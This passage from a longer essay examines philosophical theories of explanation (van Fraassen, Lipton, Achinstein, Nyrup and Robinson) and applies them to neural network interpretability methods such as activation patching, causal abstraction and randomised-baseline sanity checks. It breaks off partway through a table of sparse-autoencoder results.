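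An answer about the **training objective** starts from the penalty that training adjusted the weights to reduce on average. If the model gives probability p to the actual next word, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.71 for a probability of 49% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Favouring the recipient's name in sentences like this one helps to reduce the average penalty. Wang and colleagues speculate that the Negative Name Mover Heads exist for a similar reason, since a less confident model receives a smaller penalty when it is wrong. They also suggest that the backup heads exist because training randomly disabled parts of the network, which would favour having spares. Both suggestions are untested, but they are answers about function, which patching cannot provide.

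All four answers can be true at once, because the objective and the examples shaped the weights, and the weights and the input words determine what the heads do. But a person who wants one answer may have no use for the others. A writer who wants to know how to rephrase the sentence, for example, needs the answer about words.

Naik and Turán build an explicit version of van Fraassen's theory around this choice. The user specifies a relevance relation, meaning the kind of explanation they want, and a designer builds a program to produce explanations of that kind. With a system that classifies molecules, for example, the user may want to know which part of the molecule was responsible for the output. The relevance relation is then "is a part of", and the program looks for a small substructure that carries as much information as possible about the output. With a system that calculates probabilities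 from forensic evidence, the user may instead want arguments for its conclusion. They admit that this "kicks the can down the road", because somebody still has to find out what the user counts as a reason. For simplicity, they reduce the contrast class to "this output and not something else". The Mary and John case suggests that this loses a lot, since "rather than John" and "rather than 'the'" need different answers even when both answers are about attention heads.

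### Lipton's difference condition

The training objective is a true answer to why Mary outscores John, but a poor answer to why the model favours Mary here and John in the corrupted prompt, because the objective is the same in both cases. The philosopher Peter Lipton accounts for this with his difference condition, which says that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lipton notes in *Making a Difference* that a spark and the oxygen in the air both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. If one barn burned and the barn next door did not, the spark in the first barn explains the difference, since oxygen was present in both.

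The condition leads to the same conclusions as van Fraassen's account of the mayor with paresis. Syphilis explains why the mayor developed paresis when his brothers didn't, since they never had syphilis, but it doesn't explain why he developed it when the other members of his country club didn't, since they had syphilis too.

Activation patching is close to a mechanical search for differences of this kind. If a head produces the same output on both prompts, overwriting one output with the other changes nothing and the head scores zero, even if the model depends on it as a fire depends on oxygen. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden led. Patching between these prompts can find the components that distinguish the two people, but it misses any that only register that the answer is a country.

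Lipton's difference condition and patching can still disagree. Disabling the Name Mover Heads lowers Mary's lead by only 5%, so a test of necessity would suggest that they hardly matter. The difference condition requires only an actual cause of the model's answer that has no counterpart for the alternative. In the intact model, the Name Mover Heads copy Mary and mostly do not copy John, so they qualify even though other heads would replace them if they were disabled. This seems the better result if the question is how the model produced this answer. An engineer who wants to stop the behaviour would prefer the test of necessity.

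Lipton's rule is also narrower than van Fraassen's theory, because it admits only causes.

### Contrasts between kinds of image

Researchers working on image classifiers have recently made the contrast class an explicit part of their methods. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) explain the difference between the scores of two classes, much as Wang and colleagues did for two names. They break the classifier's internal activations into ten visual concepts per class, then calculate how much each concept adds to or subtracts from one class's lead over the other.

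One of their examples is a classifier that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. A concept that was important for recognising beagles in general contributed much less to telling them apart from foxhounds, apparently because it was evidence for both breeds. The same concept counted for more when the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with beagles less often. The answer therefore depended on the alternative, even though the topic was a beagle both times.

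The researchers checked the method on 202 pairs of classes by removing its two highest-ranked concepts. This shifted the lead between the two classes more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary, non-contrastive ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact sizes of the scores, because the concepts only approximate the classifier's activations.

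Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use a much wider contrast class. Their contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose removal changes the classification to anything else. Their "abductive" explanation is a minimal set that preserves the classification when every other concept is removed. For some pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" was enough by itself to preserve the classification.

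They tested five classifiers on satellite images and on photographs of animals and objects, and often found a great many explanations. For one set of car photographs, one search method found about 8 contrastive explanations per image and another found about 1,600. A few explanations tended to recur, however, and ten or fewer covered every image for most of the behaviours they studied. Some of the common ones were very odd. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the top explanations for classifying satellite images as annual crops. An explanation like this can pass the test of removing concepts without helping the person who asked understand the classification.

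### Working out which contrast someone means

A researcher who runs a patching experiment has to choose the alternative in advance, but people who ask why-questions in conversation seldom say which alternative they have in mind. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "Because that's where the money is." This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

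Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use this story to introduce an experiment on how people infer the missing alternative. They wrote 15 vignettes and divided 200 people into four groups. One group read a question about each vignette, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. The other three groups never saw the question. They judged what could happen next in the story, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

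The last of these judgments predicted the chosen alternative best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. So people seem to work out what the questioner found surprising after learning the outcome. They can use the outcome as a clue. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. Once readers know that Sally acted, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

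The experimenters gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Random guessing would match about 5. The models' judgments of what could have happened instead did not consistently predict which alternative they chose. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The vignettes were easier than many real questions in one respect, because they offered three alternatives to choose from, while someone who asks a chatbot why it gave a particular answer could have almost any alternative in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who put why-questions to chatbots may need to state the alternative themselves.

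## Explaining as an act directed at an audience

People who ask a why-question can usually leave the alternative unstated, because the person answering tries to work out what they want to understand. Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) builds a theory around that attempt. It starts with the act of explaining something to someone and treats an explanation as the product of that act, whereas van Fraassen had started with the question and its possible answers.

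### Achinstein's theory

Suppose a teacher answers the question "Why do the tides occur?" On Achinstein's account, she explains why they occur if she intends her words to make this understandable by getting her audience to know that they express a correct answer to the question. A teacher who says "read page 40" also wants the class to understand the tides, but she hasn't explained them, because that doesn't answer the question.

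Explaining depends on the speaker's intention, so a teacher can explain the tides to a class that fails to understand her. A liar is not explaining, because nobody who believes an answer is false can intend to give others the knowledge that it is correct.

The same words can belong to different acts. A bank clerk who says that the network refused a loan because the applicant had little saved may be explaining the refusal or making an excuse for it. Achinstein therefore identifies an explanation with an ordered pair, made up of a proposition that answers Q and a type of explaining act:

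(The tides occur because of the moon's gravitational pull; explaining why the tides occur)

Garzón Rodríguez, in *Peter Achinstein y el carácter pragmático de la explicación*, complains that Achinstein never gives an example of a pair whose second member is an act other than explaining. The clerk's excuse would be an example of such a pair.

Unlike van Fraassen, Achinstein doesn't require Q to begin with "why". One can also explain what a word means or how a machine works. Hempel's and Salmon's models were only about why things happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out, so this is not an objection to them. Achinstein's broader account suits interpretability, where researchers often want to know what a feature represents or how a circuit detects a repeated name.

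The audience affects how much the explainer has to say. If a loan applicant knows that the lender refused the loan and wants to know why, "the four-year term" is a complete explanation, because the applicant can fill in the rest. Achinstein calls such an utterance elliptical. It would explain nothing to someone who joined the conversation halfway through.

An explainer may also have to follow what Achinstein calls instructions, rules that impose conditions on answers to a question. If someone asks why GPT-2 small favours "Mary", the instruction might be to name attention heads, or to name words in the sentence. Such instructions play much the same role as van Fraassen's relevance relation. In *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, Sovrano and Vitali (2022) suggest that instructions could also set how deep an explanation should go, and that laws or ethical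 guidelines could supply such instructions.

Achinstein separates a correct explanation from one that is good for a particular audience. An explanation is correct if it correctly answers Q, but whether it produces understanding depends on what the audience already knows and cares about. A printout of the invented lender's weights, with the arithmetic that leads to a score of 3, correctly answers how the network reached its decision. The engineer would understand the decision from it, but the applicant probably would not.

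### Whether every explanation is pragmatic

In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (1985), Achinstein observes that supporters and critics of Hempel's model may mean different things by "pragmatic". He adopts Hempel's test, by which a statement about explanation is pragmatic if it mentions an explainer or an audience, or if saying what would make it true requires mentioning one. For example, "The moon's pull explains the tides to Ann" is pragmatic because it mentions an audience, Ann.

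Van Fraassen's theory surprisingly fails this test. People's interests help determine the contrast class and the relevance relation, but once both are set, the resulting statement doesn't refer to people. For example, one might say that the British failure to take Fort McHenry is an earlier event that explains why the American flag, rather than the British one, is still there. Whether this is true depends on the battle, not on who is asking.

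Achinstein thinks his own theory passes this test. On his theory, "E is an explanation of q" is true if Q is a suitable question and E pairs an answer to Q with a type of act that explains q. One can't define that type of act without mentioning explainers, because an act belongs to it only if somebody explains q by uttering something.

Garzón Rodríguez objects that mentioning the explainer or audience in a statement achieves little if its truth never depends on who they are. Achinstein had tried to meet this objection by calling a statement strongly pragmatic if its truth can vary with the explainer or audience, and weakly pragmatic if it involves them but its truth does not vary. Garzón Rodríguez replies that Hempel would call the weak kind non-pragmatic. Hempel could agree that every explanation is directed at someone and still hold that the moon's pull explains the tides for any audience.

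The best reply is that a definition may need to mention people even if they don't affect whether a particular thing fits it. It is hard to say what a vehicle is without mentioning passengers or cargo, but a bus is a vehicle whoever boards it. This reply defends Achinstein's claim that the act comes first. It doesn't show that whether something is an explanation varies between audiences, and on that point Garzón Rodríguez is right. In Achinstein's theory, the audience mainly affects whether an explanation is good.

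### Explainable to whom, and for what

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, also treat explaining as communication, but they judge it by what the audience can do afterwards. They follow philosophers who connect understanding with the ability to draw inferences. For example, we would hesitate to say that someone understands computers if they had memorised a textbook on them, including the fact that overheating damages components, but still had no idea how to stop a computer from breaking down again.

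Their definition of explainability has five parts:

- The context, C, is the conversation in which somebody claims that a system is or isn't explainable. It determines which purposes matter.
- The phenomenon, P, can be a single prediction, a model or a larger system.
- The explainer, S, can be a person, perhaps with a software tool, or a fully automatic program.
- The audience, A, is whoever needs to understand P.
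- The inferences are the ones about P that A has to be able to draw to achieve the purposes that matter in C.

P is explainable to the extent that S can give A information that lets A draw those inferences. This definition does not require S to have intentions, so it applies to software more easily than Achinstein's does.

The people discussing explainability set the purposes, and the audience may not be among them. Nyrup and Robinson imagine Mo, whose fridge has broken, saying that he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. He means that Jill could repair it, and whether he is right doesn't depend on whether Jill cares about fridges. A regulator could likewise say that a model is not explainable to patients because they can't tell when to challenge it, even if no patient has ever wanted to do so. Other accounts start from what the audience wants to know, which makes it harder to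 express disagreement about what people should be able to do.

The audience may be unable to draw the inferences it needs because the explainer keeps information secret, the audience doesn't know the technical vocabulary, or the model is too complex to reason about. Nyrup and Robinson add two less obvious obstacles, which they illustrate with an invented system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. Suppose its rule is that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule doesn't correspond to anything we recognise. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, we know what the rule refers to but not why it works. If they show the turn-off to a main road leading to the junction, we also understand why it works, so we can infer, for example, that roadworks might make the predictions unreliable.

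### Predicting recovery of consciousness

Their main case is a real model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. Its developers built it with data from a military hospital in Beijing, and it was 88% accurate on new patients, including some from another hospital. It correctly predicted the recovery of seven out of eight patients whom doctors had scored below 7 for signs of consciousness, low enough that a family could legally withdraw life support.

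The model is a very simple weighted sum of nine inputs. Some are clinical facts, such as the patient's age, and the rest measure activity in known brain areas and the connections between them. The developers said the model had good interpretability. Nyrup and Robinson consider three purposes someone might have for understanding it.

For further research, they agree with the developers. A neuroscientist can see which brain areas the model relies on and compare them with those reported in earlier studies.

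A physician who must decide whether to use the model at a hospital with a different population is worse off. If she can't wait for new tests, she has to infer whether the same correlations will hold there. One of the most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a group of connected brain areas. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and long-term meditation can all affect this activity. If the two populations differ in any of these, the predictions might fail, and neuroscientists don't yet know enough to say whether they would.

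The remaining purpose is treating patients. Suppose the model gives one patient 18 on a 23-point scale and another 13, but a blood test finds an enzyme associated with recovery only in the lower-scoring patient. The doctor has to decide which of them should get priority for treatment. The blood test adds little if the brain activity included in the model produces the enzyme, but it could matter a lot if the enzyme comes from a separate process. The doctor may also need practice in weighing such predictions. Nyrup and Robinson cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, where two specially trained nurses monitored the model and translated its outputs into actions for the doctors.

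So the model is highly explainable for research but not fully explainable for the other two purposes, even though anyone with the nine inputs could work out its prediction by hand. The missing knowledge is mostly about brains, so it seems odd to call this a failure to explain the model, and Nyrup and Robinson don't insist on it. They say that the information an audience needs may not count as an explanation of the system, and that the best remedy may be to simplify the system or train the audience. Their definition works better as an account of what people need to use a system intelligently than of what an explanation is.

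### Objections, and a revised framework

Nyrup and Robinson respond to the objection that such a flexible definition gives no objective way to judge explanations. They argue that once we know the audience and the purpose, whether information improves the relevant inferences is a matter of fact. They compare this with height, where it is a fact that someone 180 centimetres tall is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player.

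Nyrup and Robinson partly concede the objection that anything could count as a good explanation. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, then information about the stars could be a good explanation. But Nyrup and Robinson answer that this is hardly ever the only purpose. Relatives normally also want the story to be true, and the stars neither affect the patient nor enter the model's calculation.

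One can object that giving a dying patient's relatives only a coherent story is paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson would rather debate this openly than settle it by definition, because they want to leave room for the view that a meaningful story sometimes matters more than accuracy in such cases.

The 2022 definition describes an explainer giving information to an audience. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) instead describe explanation as an interaction. They draw on Activity Theory, which studies what people do in relation to their goals and tools, and apply the revised framework to feature attribution, interface design and classroom teaching about AI. They argue that the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and context, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. The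 interaction view seems to describe the sepsis nurses better, since they learned partly by working with the model.

### What an answer is worth to a listener

Nyrup and Robinson give no formula for how much better one explanation is than another. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, do. They assume that the listener has a decision to make, and value an explanation by how much it improves the result. In slightly simplified notation,

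Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a, w) − Σₐ π₀(a) R(a, w)

where m is the explanation, w is the actual causal situation and R(a, w) is the listener's reward for taking action a in that situation. The probability that the listener takes action a is π(a | m) after hearing the explanation and π₀(a) without it.

In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that contributed. While Charlie is out of the room, he asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to mention only one cause. Bob will apologise for being late in any case, but he doesn't want to bring up the birthday unnecessarily. His rewards are as follows:

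| | Only the lateness matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise for the lateness | 1 | −1 |
| Apologise for both | −1 | 1 |

Suppose only the lateness matters. Bob considers the two situations equally likely, so without an answer he has no reason to prefer either apology. If he picks one at random, his expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

Alice says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, so he learns nothing new from the literal meaning. But if the birthday had mattered too, Alice would have done better to mention it. Bob therefore infers that it didn't matter, apologises only for being late and gets a reward of 1. The goodness of her explanation is 1 − 0 = 1. If she had wrongly blamed the birthday, he would have apologised for both, and the goodness would have been −1.

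Harding and colleagues restrict "because" much more than van Fraassen did. In their model, "P because A" is true only if A helped cause P. They use this to reinterpret Hanson's road accident, in which the physician cites haemorrhage and the barrister cites negligence. Both describe parts of the same causal story, and which part they should mention depends on what their listeners have to decide. A physician who saw the crash and has to testify about whether the driver was distracted should talk about the driver, not haemorrhages. This treatment of the example is more convincing than van Fraassen's, but it doesn't allow for the variety of questions that Achinstein wanted to cover.

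Harding and colleagues give another example, meant to show that two answers can be equally informative but not equally useful. After a thatched house burns down during a drought, Bob wants to know whether to replace his own thatched roof. He doesn't know whether such fires require thatch, drought, both, or either one. In fact they require both. Learning that the thatch was a cause rules out one of his four possibilities, and so does learning that the drought was, but the thatch is what matters to his decision. However, with the rewards they chose, if Bob always took the better option, he would replace his roof after either answer, or after none. The thatch answer is more useful only if Bob sometimes makes the wrong choice.

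Speakers often don't know what the listener has to decide, so Harding and colleagues imagine a listener who must choose one factor to change and scores a point if this changes the outcome. Suppose that 10% of houses are thatched, that there is a drought 60% of the time, and that a fire requires both. Changing the roof makes a difference 60% of the time and changing the weather only 10%, so the speaker should cite the roof. If either factor were enough by itself, changing the roof would make a difference 40% of the time and changing the weather 90%, so the speaker should cite the drought. Experiments have found that people also tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both causes and the usual one when either is enough.

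In a shorter paper, *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard acknowledge that people ask scientific why-questions without facing a concrete decision, and that extending their account to such questions will take more philosophical work. They also assume that the speaker knows the causes and wants to help. A language model may not meet even the first condition when it describes its own reasoning, as Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 showed.

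### Building Achinstein's theory into software

Achinstein's definition is hard to program because it requires an intention. Sovrano and Vitali replaced the intention with a set of stock questions. In their view, someone who explains a topic also answers questions that nobody has asked, such as what a thing is, how it works and what it is for. Their software takes a collection of web pages, finds the passages most likely to answer each stock question about each concept, and displays them when the user clicks on that concept.

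Sovrano and Vitali first tested this on an IBM demonstration system that refuses a loan and lists the factors that would have to change (*From Philosophy to Interfaces*, 2021). They recruited 103 people online and kept the results of 97. About half saw IBM's fixed explanation and could search the web, while the others had the clickable version. Everyone answered seven questions, such as what counts as a credit inquiry and how an account becomes delinquent.

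People with the clickable version gave more correct answers (p = 0.036). If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in favour of the clickable version would arise by chance 3.6% of the time. Its users also seemed to take longer and be less satisfied, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The later study compared three tools by testing them on 68 students. One provided the system's output and a document that would run to more than 50 printed pages. Another let students click on concepts but answered only "how" and "why" questions. The third answered more kinds of stock questions and let students type their own. Each student used one tool to answer a quiz about the loan system, and 55 of them did the same for a system that predicts heart disease. The main analysis included only students with middling scores on a test of how much they enjoy thinking.

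Students with the fullest tool did better than those with the long document on both the loan quiz (p = 0.009) and the heart disease quiz (p = 0.032). However, Sovrano and Vitali made three comparisons for each measure, and only the loan result remains significant after correcting for this. They also excluded three students from the loan results for getting every question wrong, and all three had used the fullest tool.

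Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that they tested a small group of students and can't fully separate the effect of the explanations from that of the interface. But the fullest tool beat the "how" and "why" tool even on loan questions that students could answer from the opening page, which suggests that easier navigation doesn't fully explain its advantage. Still, these results give little support to Achinstein's theory. The software doesn't intend to make anything understandable, and it gives every user the same answer to the same stock question, leaving each of them to choose what to open. The quizzes also measured whether people could find correct answers, not whether a refused applicant could go on to get a loan.

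## The objection that anything could count as an explanation

Nyrup and Robinson concede that information about the stars could be a good explanation for relatives who want only a coherent story. Astrology had already appeared in the best-known attack on van Fraassen's theory. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987, Kitcher and Salmon (1997) argue that the theory lets almost anything explain almost anything, because its formal definition doesn't restrict the relevance relation R.

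### From any truth to any other

In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, so one can define R simply by listing what it relates. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, uses this to build a question to order:

1. Take any two truths, A and B. Here A will be "Paris is in France" and B "the invented lender refused the loan".
2. Make B the topic, and let the contrast class X contain only B and its denial.
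3. Let R relate A to this topic and contrast class, and nothing else to anything: R = {(A, (B, X))}.
4. Check the presuppositions. B is true, its denial is false, and one truth, A, bears the relation R to (B, X).

The question arises as long as the background knowledge K implies B and doesn't wrongly imply that there is no answer. Its only direct answer is that the lender refused the loan, rather than not refusing it, because Paris is in France. This answer is true, given how little van Fraassen means by "because".

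Van Fraassen's three tests of an answer do not reliably exclude the answer about Paris. It is probable, because everyone knows where Paris is, and it has no rivals, because R admits no other answer. It can also pass the test of favouring, although the location of Paris doesn't make a refusal any likelier. This is because K(Q), the part of the background knowledge used in this test, depends on context. Since Paris is in France and the lender refused the loan, the conditional "if Paris is in France, then the lender refused the loan" is true in the logician's sense, which requires no connection between the two facts. Suppose K(Q) contains this conditional but not the location of Paris. K(Q) doesn't imply the refusal by itself, but it does once we add A, so the answer gets the highest marks for favouring.

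Kitcher and Salmon's own example is less artificial. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. An astrologer answers with a true description of the positions of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth, from which the date follows by astrological theory. Kitcher and Salmon say we should reject the question, because twentieth-century science doesn't recognise astral influence as a relevance relation. They think van Fraassen can't reject it, and can't rate the answer poorly either, since the description is consistent with what we know.

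If van Fraassen doesn't restrict the relevance relation R, anything can count as an explanation. If he does, Kitcher and Salmon argue, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observable facts, which his empiricism denies. Kitcher still considers the theory of why-questions a real contribution. He thinks it explains how people's questions relate to explanations, and that the main remaining task is to say which relevance relations are genuine.

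### Accepted science first, then context

Alan Richardson replied in a 1992 talk that Kitcher and Salmon had misread van Fraassen. Lloyd and Anderson took up this reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), citing van Fraassen's statement in *The Scientific Image* that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and context determines only which of those are explanatorily relevant. Since no accepted science includes astral influence, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy just as his critics do.

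Kitcher and Salmon quote the same passage but treat it as a rule for grading answers. Lloyd and Anderson call this a basic logical error, because it is pointless to complain about an answer's grade when everyone agrees that we should reject the question. The reply also lets us reject the question about Paris. Cani quotes Richardson as saying that the shared theories rule out such "silly relations".

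This is a fair reading of van Fraassen, though the restriction comes from his informal discussion, not his formal definition. The restriction is also ambiguous. He writes of factors that are objectively relevant "or which the scientific theory lists as" objectively relevant, and these are different factors in a community whose best theory is astrology. If the theory's list determines relevance, Kennedy's horoscope explains the date of his death to that community, a result Cani accepts. If the factors must be objectively relevant, the horoscope explains nothing to anybody, but then van Fraassen needs the objective relations that Kitcher and Salmon said he was missing.

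Lloyd and Anderson choose the list. Salmon had hoped to find objective relevance in Peter Railton's ideal explanatory text, but Lloyd and Anderson point out that we can consult such a text only through current science. A realist and a pragmatist with the same evidence should therefore accept and reject the same questions. That seems right, and it is enough for a settled science. But a realist will still want to say that the astrologers were wrong about what explained the death, not just that their theory differed from ours.

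### When the science is unsettled

Lloyd and Anderson also consider people who disagree about the science. Bill notices that only one subject in a group developed lung cancer and asks Dick and Jane why, with smoking history as the relevance relation. Jane's biomedical theory counts smoking as relevant, so she answers that this subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. If he got this belief from a tarot reader, he can't reject the question and can at most say that he doesn't know the answer. But if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, he may reject the question.

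When two scientific theories are both defensible, the reply allows one person to accept a question that another rejects. This is the case for neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes three competing hypotheses about how networks encode information: in individual units, in directions or flat subspaces of the space of activations, or in arbitrarily curved regions of that space. There is evidence for each. A researcher who accepts the third can ask questions that a researcher who accepts the second would reject, and accepted science does not yet settle which hypothesis is right. The paper proves that this freedom can do harm.

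### Matching a network to an algorithm

The proof concerns causal abstraction, a precise definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding states.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model completes the Mary and John sentence by working out whether the giver is the first or second person named (here the second) and then choosing the other person. The researcher takes another sentence in which the giver is named first, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". In the algorithm, copying the value "first" from this sentence into the original one changes the answer from Mary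 to John. The researcher then copies the corresponding part of the network's state and checks whether the network's answer also changes to John. This is activation patching with the result predicted in advance from the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The "corresponding part" is hard to find because a variable need not be stored in particular units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the network's state in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between the two runs and convert the result back. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

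Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, provided the following assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
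- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network and the algorithm give the same outputs.

The result holds because a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm itself. The map can recover the input from any state, so it can in effect look up what the algorithm would output after any swap and choose a state that makes the network output it. The map plays the same role for networks that Kitcher's made-to-order R played for ordinary facts. The construction, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting, doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from limited data.

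Their experiments show that people often can. In one task, a small network learned almost perfectly to detect whether two pairs of vectors were either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed easy to find in the network's early layers and much harder to find in the third, but flexible maps found them nearly perfectly in every layer. The most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights. The exception was an algorithm that began by copying the first vector. No map did much better than 50% on it, apparently because even the flexible maps were too small.

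The other task was a version of the Mary and John problem, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learned it. A flexible map matched untrained models of every size to the algorithm with 100% accuracy, although an untrained model cannot complete the sentence. The 410-million-weight model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps improved roughly in step with the model.

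*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem with an older philosophical problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive view of what it means to run a program, almost any physical system runs almost any program, because one can always find some mapping between their states. Causal abstraction imposes the kind of causal requirements that many philosophers expected to prevent this, but the problem returns if the mapping is unrestricted.

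### Limiting the map

The obvious remedy is to limit the map, and there is some evidence about which limits help. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy fell sharply. A map that works only for names it was trained on has probably memorised them. Kitcher's relation has the same defect, since it covers one refusal but not the next applicant. But flexible maps did succeed on new sentences with familiar names, so the test cases have to differ enough from the training cases.

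Requiring the map to be linear is not sufficient. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a thought experiment about a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connections to anything later, so it can't affect the output. Some invented numbers show what happens next:

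| | Inert gender unit | Direction that controls the verb |
|---|---|---|
| "The man …" | −2 | −1 (singular) |
| "The woman …" | 2 | −1 (singular) |
| "The man …" after the swap | 0 | 1 (plural) |

The swap copies only the component along the diagonal between the two directions. The sentences differ by 4 on the gender unit, and the swap splits that difference evenly, adding 2 to each column. This makes the verb plural, as if the model had an absurd rule that women take plural verbs.

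The researchers found such a "parasite feature" for this absurd rule in a real model, Pythia-1B, without adding any unit. They also found one for a hypothesis people had taken seriously, which is that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a 1. Under this hypothesis, replacing the supposed carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps that could only rotate the state did not reliably produce such changes, but maps that could also stretch and skew just two of the new coordinates did.

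They then erased those two coordinates. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after erasing two random coordinates. So the two coordinates can control the answer, but the model hardly seems to use them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models sometimes compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2 small did when researchers disabled its Name Mover Heads.

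An effect that is too large is another warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training and so cannot add anything of its own. In one small model reading film reviews, swapping a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. The effects of the parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and the learned part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. The learned direction leaves out the parts of the state that would have moved the answer the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. A benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects will therefore tend to favour this exaggeration.

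### Explaining an untrained network

One can also run the method on a model that has no learned behavior to explain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. When they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, some of the maps still looked plausible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the point. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that responded to them, because the analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper collects similar results for networks with random weights, covering most of the popular methods in interpretability, and proposes a test.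 Apply the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If an unrestricted map scored 100% on the trained network and on all 20 copies, the p-value would be 21/21 = 1, and the perfect score would be no evidence that the trained network had learned the algorithm.

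The paper applies the test to probes, simple models that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. In every layer of the language model BERT, probes told positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, but not significantly better than probes of 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places clearly passed in the final layers of Pythia-160M, so the test does not reject everything.

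The information may still be present when there is a failure. The words of a review already indicate whether it is positive, and much of this survives a pass through random layers. The randomised copies in effect supply a contrast class. If we ask why a probe can read the sentiment here rather than doing no better than chance, the answer is mostly about the words. If we ask instead why it can read the sentiment here when it can't in an untrained network, our question has a false presupposition, or at least one for which this experiment found no good evidence.

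More recent studies randomise other things. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but held part of the sparse autoencoder at or near its random starting values, which limits what it can learn about the network's features. On standard measures, the restricted versions came close to the fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
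|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features seem | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

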